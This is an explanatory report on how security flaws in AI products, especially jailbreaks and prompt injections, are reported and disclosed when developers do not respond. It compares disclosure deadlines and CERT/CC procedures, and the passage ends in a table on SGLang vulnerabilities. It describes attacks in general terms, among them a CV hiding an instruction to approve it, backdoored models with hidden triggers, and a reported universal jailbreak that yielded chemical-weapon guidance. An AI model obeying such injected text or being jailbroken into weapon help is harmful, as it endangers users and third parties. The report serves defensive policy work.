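# Publishing working attacks against AI products whose developers will not respond

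## How security flaws are reported and what counts as an attack on an AI product

Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which someone who finds a security flaw in a product tells the people who can fix it and, eventually, the public. Security researchers and software companies developed its customs over about thirty years, mostly for operating systems, browsers and servers. Researchers now apply them to AI products: chatbots, coding assistants, robots, and model files that anyone can download.

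The customs for reporting security flaws assume that the developer, meaning whoever makes and maintains the product, will answer the report. Sometimes the developer doesn't answer, or answers but doesn't fix the flaw. The finder, the person or group that discovered the flaw, then has four options. They can stay silent, which does not protect users from the next person who discovers it. They can give the report to a coordinator, a third party that passes reports to developers, sets dates and publishes notices. They can warn users by naming the product and the danger but withholding the method. Or they can publish a working exploit, which is code, input or a procedure that carries out the attack as published. Some finders publish only a proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, often built to do something harmless. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether releasing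 the full exploit does more good than harm.

### Who takes part, and the usual course of a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). Much of the standard vocabulary comes from its guides. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* distinguishes the finder of a flaw from the reporter, who notifies the developer (usually called the "vendor" in security writing), though one person often fills both roles. A deployer is an organisation that has to install the fix or take another protective step. With AI, this is typically a company that runs or builds on someone else's model.

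The developer and deployer of an AI product are sometimes the same company, which affects how quickly a repair can reach users. A company that runs a chatbot on its own machines fills both roles, so it can change the product for every user in an afternoon. A company that distributes a desktop program or a model file has to wait for each deployer to act.

The finder of a weakness usually writes privately to the developer, with enough detail to reproduce it. The developer validates the report, which means checking that the problem is real, and ranks it against the other reports waiting. A repair follows, ideally a patch, otherwise advice on how to work around the problem. Then the developer, the finder or a coordinator publishes an advisory, and deployers install the repair. The embargo is the period before publication when those who know about the weakness agree to keep it private. CERT/CC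 describes the participants as repeatedly asking what they should do with the knowledge and who else needs it, until they have nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

If the developer never replies, this sequence stops at validation. Nobody with access to the product's internals has confirmed the problem, no fix is under way as far as the finder can tell, and the embargo has no natural end.

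### Non-disclosure, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

Under non-disclosure, people who know about a weakness never publish it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the weakness privately, and it is published after it has been fixed or on an agreed date. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the technical details whether or not a fix exists.

The case for coordinating with developers rests on timing. CERT/CC warns that publicizing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. But in its early questions and answers on disclosure policy, CERT/CC also conceded that where no responsible channel for publication exists, finders often feel they have to go public to pressure the developer to act. Full disclosure often follows an attempt at coordination in which one side doesn't respond.

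Coordinated disclosure became the norm through deadlines. The Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 as a place to share vulnerabilities openly because CERT was handling them poorly, according to a post on a practitioner's blog, flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. Goerzen and Coleman (2022) recount in *Wearing Many Hats* that hackers of that decade negotiated the acceptance of full disclosure as a research practice, which helped them gain professional standing. In 2000 the hacker "rain forest puppy" circulated a policy that gave developers five working days to reply to a report, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*. That October, Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that CERT/CC would publish the reports it received after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for extenuating circumstances. Christey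 and Wysopal (2002) tried to make such practices an internet standard in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Their draft, which lapsed, allowed finders to publish if the developer was not responsive enough. On Bugtraq, Christey (2002) defended the draft's 30-day wait by arguing that nobody had good figures for how long repairs really took. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the phrase "responsible disclosure" because the dispute between its supporters and those of full disclosure was getting in the way of protecting customers. Householder and colleagues reported in 2017 that most developers and researchers in traditional computing had settled on allowing some time for a fix before publication.

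### What an attacker can attack: code, behaviour and weights

These reporting practices developed around faults that a patch can remove. AI products have plenty of those, but they also have weaknesses that no patch removes, and an embargo may help very little with them.

Most of an AI product is ordinary software wrapped around a model, such as code that logs users in, stores their conversations, opens files and calls other programs. A simple example of a flaw in this software is a program that runs malicious code hidden in a model file when it loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* assigns this fault to the loading software and the file format, because converting the file to a safe format or switching software removes the danger. Someone who finds such a fault can expect, as with a browser bug, a corrected version that users can install.

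Attacks on a model's behaviour are harder to block. In a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, someone gives a model an input that makes it produce what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse, such as dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so a published exploit endangers different people in the two cases.

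David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, for example, and the database carries it out. Programmers learned to stop that by keeping commands and data strictly separate. They can't enforce that separation in a language model, which receives one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inherent in that process distinguishes instructions from text the model should only read. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks, and each measure makes an attack less likely to succeed. Filters that block known phrases do little, because attackers can reword an attack without limit. David C advises restricting what the system can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should have no access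 to powerful tools while it reads.

An individual prompt injection flaw may still be fixable. The public vulnerability database GCVE lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform where teams store code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The entry gives fixed versions for three release lines. Such a fix can block one route of attack in one product, but it does not give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from data.

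Some weaknesses are in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Many developers release these as open weights, which anyone can download, copy, alter and run. NVIDIA gives the example of a backdoored image classifier, which mislabels every picture containing a hidden trigger because someone slipped malicious samples into its training data. The developer can't fix this by correcting a line of code, but can retrain the model and release a new file. Each deployer then has to learn of the new file and switch to it, and copies of the old one go on working as before. Jailbreaks of open weights are similarly hard to fix, because the developer cannot put a filter in front of a copy on someone else's machine.

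### Why researchers proposed the word "flaw"

In software security, a vulnerability is roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Many complaints about AI do not fit this definition. For example, a model that its developer advertises as unbiased does harm if it treats one group of people worse than others, even though no one has broken into the system.

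Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, therefore proposed "flaw" as a wider term, covering any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope its designers defined. Besides the problem of bias, they had practical reasons. Everybody expects a model to make mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one message is close to worthless, while a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. A claim of bias needs enough cases to be statistically valid. Remedies differ too, since a developer may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. Outsiders usually cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, so after a repair they can no longer reproduce the problem they reported.

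This definition measures a model against its developer's own statement of purpose, so a developer who states that purpose narrowly will have fewer flaws counted. Cattell and colleagues addressed part of this problem by proposing a way to bring common but unforeseen uses into scope, and an independent panel to settle disputes.

More recently, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It uses "incident" only for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. A jailbreak is therefore a flaw under this definition, whether or not anyone has misused it.

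How a flaw is labelled affects its finder, because companies route reports by label. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other bypasses of its content policies from its policy for cataloguing vulnerabilities, and asks people to report them through separate channels. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found that Google recognises four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. They also found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and they think this contributes to the number of jailbreaks that people post straight to social media.

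### What a CVE identifier certifies

People who find a security flaw often want a CVE identifier for it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability its own number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. In the notes from a July 2026 forum of several hundred people who work with the catalogue, one speaker calls it a naming system (CVE Program, 2026). Another points out that an entry establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether anybody should give it priority.

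A CVE number requires only modest evidence that a vulnerability exists. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and many of them are developers covering their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, require an issuer to have "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and an issuer that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a number. The nonprofit MITRE, the issuer of last resort, assesses the evidence as far as is practical and asks the requester to express a good-faith belief that the vulnerability is valid. Issuers can later mark an entry as disputed or reject it. A number also does not mean that a repair exists, since issuers should assign one either way.

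A developer cannot keep a vulnerability out of the catalogue indefinitely by staying silent. A developer that issues its own catalogue numbers gets the first chance to assign one. If the vulnerability is already public and the developer refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, direct another issuer to number it. A cautious finder cannot rely on this 72-hour limit while the vulnerability remains private.

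The CVE catalogue covers only some flaws in AI products. The CVE Program forbids issuers from accepting or rejecting a report solely because the product uses AI. It also tells them that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, which seems to exclude many jailbreaks. NVIDIA would go further and reserve CVE numbers for flaws in the software around a model, with a possible exception for deliberately poisoned weights. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a CVE working group took a similar position in a draft playbook in October 2025, emphasising that most problems arise in applications of models.

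In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) used a thought experiment to explore what would change if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Maugeri (2025) wrote in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* that it was still unclear whether the CVE programme was ready for AI. The lack of a CVE number is therefore poor evidence that an attack on an AI product is fake or harmless. OpenAI, for example, generally does not reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers, so a serious weakness in a hosted chatbot can appear and disappear without ever entering the CVE catalogue.

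## When a developer counts as unresponsive, and why AI developers do not answer

Someone who reports a flaw and hears nothing has to decide when the developer has had a fair chance to respond. Several security organisations have written rules for this, mostly for ordinary software, and they disagree about how long to wait.

### CERT/CC's test of non-response

A detailed test appears in CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC would consider a developer non-responsive when all of these are true:

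1. The finder and the developer have already been in contact about the flaw.
2. The finder has tried repeatedly to reach the developer.
3. The developer has not responded for at least two weeks.
4. A date has passed. This is either the publication date they agreed on or, if they never agreed on one, six weeks after the developer's last response.

The two-week condition only matters if the finder and developer had agreed on a publication date, because without one the finder has to wait six weeks anyway. Suppose they agreed to publish on 30 September and the developer last wrote on 25 September. On 1 October the date has passed, but the developer has been quiet for only six days, so the finder should keep trying until 9 October.

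Once a developer counts as unresponsive, the finder may publish or take the report to a coordinator. If the finder chooses to publish, CERT/CC recommends sending the developer a courtesy copy a few days beforehand. CERT/CC's *Somebody Stops Replying* justifies this on the grounds that people often go quiet because their attention has shifted, and that an advance copy can expose a technical misunderstanding.

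CERT/CC gives the example of Ammar Askar, who in 2015 published a flaw that crashed Minecraft servers. The game's developer, Mojang, had ignored two requests for an update, and he concluded that it had not tried to fix the flaw. In fact, Mojang had written a fix but never tested it against his proof of concept, which still crashed the server. Askar later wrote that he should probably have given a final warning. That would have delayed him a few days, and Mojang might have learned that its fix did not work.

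Waiting to publish is voluntary unless the finder has signed a binding agreement, and CERT/CC calls the embargo a courtesy to the developer. The embargo ends early if attackers are already using the flaw, and CERT/CC then wants everyone involved to be ready to publish whatever advice they have. A finder also does not have to wait indefinitely for a developer who keeps answering but makes no progress.

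### Developers who cannot be found, and developers who refuse

CERT/CC has a separate rule for finders who can't locate any contact for the developer. They may publish or ask a coordinator to keep trying, and CERT/CC sets no waiting period. It says hard-to-reach developers often become easier to reach after someone publishes a vulnerability or two without their involvement.

The finder may also publish without waiting if the developer reads the report and declines to act. In CERT/CC's view, the finder's implied obligation to the developer effectively ends at that point. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a similar rule. When a developer refuses to fix a problem, the team publishes the technical details with the label "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the refusal (Google Project Zero, 2019). It reasons that a problem the developer does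 not consider a security matter is an ordinary bug that anyone may discuss. The team finds that developers are usually good at judging the security risk of what it reports.

That reasoning does not apply well to jailbreaks. A developer may exclude all jailbreaks from its reporting programme, including one that makes the model give instructions for a weapon. The exclusion frees the finder from any duty to wait, but it does not show that publishing the method would be safe.

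CERT/CC's rules have a gap for developers who have a working address but never reply to the first message. The rule for unreachable developers does not quite apply, because the finder has found a contact. The test of non-response does not apply either, because it assumes an earlier exchange. Some security companies have written their own rules for this case.

### How long different organisations wait

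When CERT/CC itself coordinates a case, it still uses the 45-day deadline it adopted in 2000. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline of 30 or 15 days would not realistically help.

The AI security company HiddenLayer normally waits 60 days before publishing. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, a developer who does not acknowledge a report within 15 days counts as non-responsive, and HiddenLayer then publishes after 45 days. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), the security firm modzero allows 90 days but publishes immediately if the developer has not answered several messages in the first 14 days. It does this to push the developer into acknowledging the flaw and starting a discussion.

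Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* also gives developers 90 days to release a patch. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install it. A developer who is nearly finished can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days. The team has no shorter deadline for developers who don't reply. Since July 2025, however, it has publicly named the developer, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report (Willis, 2025). This tells users early that a problem exists without revealing how to exploit it.

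An invented case shows how much the rules differ. A finder reports a flaw in an AI coding assistant to its developer on 1 September 2026. In one version the developer never replies, and in the other it replies on 10 September, promises to investigate and then stops responding. In both versions the finder sends several reminders, the two sides never agree on a publication date, the developer releases no patch, and there are no known attacks using the flaw.

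| Rule applied | Publication if the developer never replies | Publication if the developer replies once, on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's test for finders | No date, because the test assumes earlier contact | From 22 October |
| CERT/CC as coordinator, told on 1 September | 16 October | 16 October |
| HiddenLayer | 16 October | 31 October |
| modzero | 15 September | 30 November |
| Google Project Zero | 30 November | 30 November |

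The HiddenLayer dates rest on the assumption that both its periods start on 1 September. If the developer never replies, modzero publishes eleven weeks before Project Zero. A single reply delays publication by eleven weeks at modzero, about two weeks at HiddenLayer and not at all at Project Zero. A rule that punishes silence this heavily gets developers to acknowledge reports, but it also rewards developers who acknowledge a report and then do nothing about it.

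These periods are about to get shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time the company gives other developers from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If a developer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator, but the deadline keeps running, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It previously waited 30 days to do this, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026). Google's Project Zero will also shorten its deadline, to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, Arghire reported in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026).

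Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days because of the risk of rediscovery. A 90-day wait made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private that long, but AI now finds flaws quickly, so someone else is more likely to find the same one during the wait (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). This strengthens the case for a short embargo, but it does not address CERT/CC's doubt that a large organisation can repair things faster.

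OpenAI does not commit to a strict timetable for disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally requires the developer's consent before publication, with several exceptions. One exception applies when the recipient of the report may be unreachable or unresponsive, but the policy does not define either term in days.

The best evidence that deadlines work comes from Google Project Zero. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent over a decade letting developers decide when to make repairs. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025 the team had made 2,131 reports under a 90-day deadline, and only 95 had become public without a patch. The team also saw one developer respond 40% faster over seven years. But these reports came from Google and often went to companies such as Apple and Microsoft,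 which have security teams to receive them. A student writing to a small AI company can't expect the same success rate.

A developer can miss a deadline without ignoring the report. In early November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue reports, five of which concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### What AI developers promise in writing

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied what AI companies offer people who report flaws. They drew their sample of 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists of products in nine AI categories. For each company, they searched a database of the standard contact files that websites can post for people who find flaws. They also checked the company's own site and searched the web and three bug bounty platforms, which host programmes that pay for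 reports.

They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 gave little more than an address. About 16% had a policy for receiving reports but paid nothing, and 40% paid rewards. Only 8% of companies that provide AI models had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. Someone who attacks a machine-learning platform therefore usually can't find an address to write to, unlike someone who attacks a well-known chatbot.

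Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To test the method, two of them separately classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that break ordinary security. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions and prompt injection in 10 of 14. Jailbreaking was in scope in 3 of 11 mentions and hallucination in 1 of 7. These counts are small, so a few revised policies could change the proportions considerably.

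Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These explain how to report AI flaws. Nine actively encourage such reports, and 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays no reward.
- **Silent (115 companies).** These accept security reports, but their own policies do not mention AI. For 49 of them, an outside platform hosts the policy and lets finders label a report as an AI flaw, with no assurance that the company will accept it.
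- **Restrictive (103 companies).** This group consists of the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for example, declares attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

These profiles describe documents, so they are a poor guide to which developers will answer an email. The "silent" group includes the code editor Cursor, but its developer has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Google is among the nine companies that most encourage AI reports, but it does not accept jailbreaks as vulnerabilities.

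Many companies promise to reply. Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on response times, compared with 31% of the others. Some give a fixed period, while others offer only to respond as soon as possible. Piao and colleagues did not test whether companies keep these commitments, which would require tracking real reports or surveying the people who send them. They recommend further work with people who find flaws. They also mention an earlier case in which Boucher and colleagues reported a text-encoding attack to several makers of commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

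The study has other limitations. The researchers could not see the terms of private programmes or internal testing, and they may have missed some contact addresses, although a finder would probably have missed them too. Gartner's lists favour established products, so the results may not hold for small companies that build on someone else's model. Policies change quickly. The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023.

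### No channel, or no place for jailbreaks

The simplest reason for silence is that nobody at the company has the job of answering. CERT/CC's *Unresponsive Vendor* lists other causes: the company has not thought about reports, believes its software is already good enough, or assumes that anyone who writes in is a malicious hacker. Piao and colleagues suspect that many AI companies are young and put growth ahead of security procedures. Neglect can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against the electronics maker ASUS partly because it lacked an adequate process for handling reports, and made similar complaints in its filings against HTC America and Fandango. None of these cases was about an AI model.

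The large AI developers have people who receive security reports, but many of these companies exclude jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) name Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, have both tried to report jailbreaks.

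In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, to the address xAI gives for problems with its models. His screenshots of harmful answers included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of a single report, and someone at xAI may have read it and acted without telling him. But he had no way of knowing that, and a finder can only act on what the developer communicates.

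An automated reply shows that the message arrived, but not that a person has seen it, so it is unclear whether the tests of non-response would count it as an answer. If it does not count, modzero's rule would allow publication after 14 days, provided the finder kept writing. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, because criminals could use it before the developer repairs the model.

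In policy text collected by Piao and colleagues, Google argues for excluding jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google also thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, because fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. Google relies instead on the feedback options inside its products.

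The argument about the user's own session makes sense for account security, since someone who jailbreaks a chatbot does not break into another customer's account. But weapon instructions endanger people outside the conversation, so the jailbreak could still do harm. The argument about feasibility is stronger, because attackers can keep rewording an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples, so a report may help close off one class of attack even if others still work. Even if Google is right that it can't fully solve the problem, that is not a reason to give a finder no acknowledgement.

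CERT/CC advises developers to treat a vulnerability report that falls outside their programme as if it were in scope, provided they can repair the vulnerability. Some AI companies do something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models, but the company welcomes jailbreak reports at an email address given in the policy. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and sets no separate time for jailbreaks.

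Anthropic gives researchers outside the bounty programmes somewhere to report a jailbreak that helps with weapons of mass destruction, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that they have nowhere safe to report one looks too strong. It is less certain that reporting is safe for the researcher. Testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's usage rules, and a developer's "safe harbour", its promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, may not cover work that the policy excludes.

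Companies also leave out AI problems other than jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the companies to about 320 incidents in a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, yet only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of visible harms such as misinformation. Still, many people who notice harmful output will find that the reporting channel is meant for other problems.

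### Confidentiality terms

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through bounty programmes covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal jailbreaks without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

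Such an agreement makes a voluntary embargo contractually binding. If the developer stops replying, the finder can't wait six weeks and then publish, and may not be free to warn a government or another affected developer. Some researchers therefore refuse to sign. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was a lot to ask. They also report that many people publish their jailbreaks on X instead.

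Developers have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A jailbreak that gets a model to give weapon instructions could do serious harm if it became public before the developer fixed the flaw, and few people would want the dangerous answers published at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but they would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

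Anthropic's ordinary disclosure policy is less restrictive. It supports a researcher's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the researcher has to wait for written notice from Anthropic, and the policy sets no date after which they may publish without it. By contrast, from January 2027 Anthropic will normally give other developers 30 or 45 days before it publishes flaws in their software. Similarly, HiddenLayer gives other companies 60 days but asks people who find flaws in its own products for at least 90 days' notice.

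Anthropic has made an exception for cyberattacks. In 2026 it opened an unpaid programme for reporting jailbreaks that make its Claude Fable 5 model help with them. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure. Days after Fable 5's launch, the US government had shut down access to it over an alleged cyber jailbreak, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled reports well. This explanation is their inference, but it fits the timing. Whatever the motive, the programme shows that a leading developer can accept jailbreak reports without demanding permanent secrecy.

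### Fear of liability

A developer might also stay silent because a lawyer advised it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting a model's risks because the record could help someone prove negligence in court. An acknowledged jailbreak report would be such a record. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from that position.

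This shows a motive, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. Ignoring reports is also a weak legal strategy. The finder keeps a copy of the email, so a later plaintiff may be able to show that the developer was warned and did nothing. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against ASUS shows that poor handling of reports can itself get a company into legal trouble. Fear of liability may explain a cautious or vague reply better than it explains silence.

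Many finders get an answer but no repair. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many of the leading developers, and in Gleave's experience they listen. But they also dispute how serious a finding is, set the repair schedule themselves and do not guarantee that they will act. Developers usually grade jailbreaks by criteria they do not publish, so the finder has little basis for an appeal. This is one reason Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse.

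### More reports than people can handle

Some developers want to answer but can't keep up. The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that by 26 August 2026 Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 392 projects and knew of patches for 421 of those vulnerabilities, or 18%. By 2 November the number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled to 5,087, across 680 projects, while the number of known patches had risen by half to 629, or 12% of the vulnerabilities disclosed.

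By the November count, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, which leaves 29% without a recorded response. Part of that gap has innocent causes. Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days before the count. It had also sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them first, so some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before and that it takes their workload into account. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

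These figures cover open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, rather than AI products. They show that a maintainer can leave a valid report unanswered without acting in bad faith. A large AI company has less of an excuse, because it can hire people to handle reports. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for reports sent to AI developers.

A new inbox for reports will not help if nobody has time to read them. *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute, broadly welcomed disclosure programmes for jailbreaks but warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable work, as Infosecurity Magazine recounted in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. A developer should first have mature security management and disclosure processes, or it might mishandle the reports,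 according to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*.

The two bodies also advised developers to define the programme's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. A developer should look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting the public, so that its staff don't receive many reports of known problems. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique number.

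When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product feedback, they could mark a response as unsafe but could not describe the jailbreak method. They received no acknowledgement and had no way to track whether anyone had acted on their feedback.

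## What outside coordinators do when a developer stays silent

A finder who gets no answer can hand the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which takes cases about AI products as well as ordinary software. In 2025 and 2026, CERT/CC published notes on open-source software for running models, on jailbreaks of the best-known chatbots and on AI voice agents. Few of the developers in these cases replied to CERT/CC on the record.

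### How CERT/CC takes on a case

The finder starts by filling in a reporting form. Staff at CERT/CC check the report as well as they can and decide whether to take the case. They consider how widely the problem reaches and whether their involvement would add anything, and they may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or because they lack the time. The finder can ask them to reconsider if new details emerge or the developer's cooperation changes, according to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*. A finder who was refused while the developer was still answering therefore has reason to try again if the developer stops.

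*Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE)* describes the web platform that CERT/CC develops itself and uses for the cases it accepts. A new report has the status "pending". If CERT/CC accepts it, the status changes to "open" and the case gets a number beginning with VU#. "Closed" can mean either that CERT/CC refused the case or that it has finished with it, and an outsider can't tell which from the label alone.

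CERT/CC then adds the affected developers to the case, and each receives an email. Everyone in the case can read the finder's original report and write in a shared discussion. CERT/CC prefers this to relaying messages because it is faster when several developers are involved and takes less moderating. Participants can also write privately to CERT/CC, but they can't use that inbox to reach the finder or another developer, according to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*.

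If one jailbreak works on five chatbots, each of the five companies can read the entire original report in the shared space, including whatever it contains about the other four. That is useful for repairs, but a finder should consider who will see the report before attaching a file of harmful outputs.

Finders who fear a legal threat can take part under a pseudonym. CERT/CC suggests a temporary email address and an invented display name, which is all the developer will see. A finder can send in a report without a VINCE account, but needs one to follow the case and answer questions about it.

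CERT/CC asks the developer whether the vulnerability is real, whether a release already fixes it, when a fix might arrive if not, and whether the developer needs more information. A developer who believes the report is wrong can explain why. Even a short answer would tell the finder far more than the automated reply Barton-Cooper got from xAI.

Meanwhile, the 45-day disclosure period is running, though CERT/CC's pages differ slightly on when it starts. Under its disclosure policy, the period starts with the initial report, but according to its guides for finders and developers, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the developer. The gap is usually small because CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as practical, but it can matter when CERT/CC brings a developer into a case late.

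If the developer never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert "downstream" companies that build the product into their own. It sends the developer a reminder and then publishes an advisory called a Vulnerability Note. It normally shares a draft with the developer and the finder one to two weeks before publication. A silent developer should therefore get several chances to respond, including the kind of final warning that Askar later wished he had given Mojang.

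The note has an entry for each developer that CERT/CC contacted. CERT/CC includes any statement from the developer word for word, even if it arrives after publication or contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment. If the developer hasn't sent one, the entry reads "We have not received a statement from the vendor" and the developer's status is usually "Unknown". CERT/CC uses that status even for flaws that it describes in detail and has given CVE numbers, so "Unknown" reflects the lack of an answer and doesn't cast doubt on the flaw.

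A finder who gives a case to CERT/CC can still publish at any time, because CERT/CC regards the finder as the owner of the information. CERT/CC has the final say only over what appears on its own site and when. This is much less restrictive than the confidentiality terms of the weapons-related bounty programmes. It also means that CERT/CC can't promise a developer that the attack will stay unpublished for 45 days.

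The finder may get a CVE number out of the process. CERT/CC intends every eligible vulnerability it coordinates to have one, and it assigns the number itself when the developer can't or won't. It passes these numbers to the public catalogue even if it doesn't publish a note of its own.

### SGLang: five notes in five months

SGLang is open-source software that organisations use to run large language models, including those from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, on their own servers. In April 2026 The Hacker News reported that users of GitHub, which hosts its code, had bookmarked the project 26,100 times and copied it over 5,500 times. Those figures show considerable interest in the project but are a poor guide to how many servers run it.

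Between 12 March and 30 July 2026, CERT/CC published five notes on SGLang, covering 14 vulnerabilities. Most were ordinary programming faults in the software around the model. Many arose because the program accepted data in a format that can carry instructions as well as information, without checking where the data came from.

| Note published | Vulnerabilities | What an attacker could do | Repair |
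|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 3 | Run code on the machine | Version 0.5.10, by 7 April |
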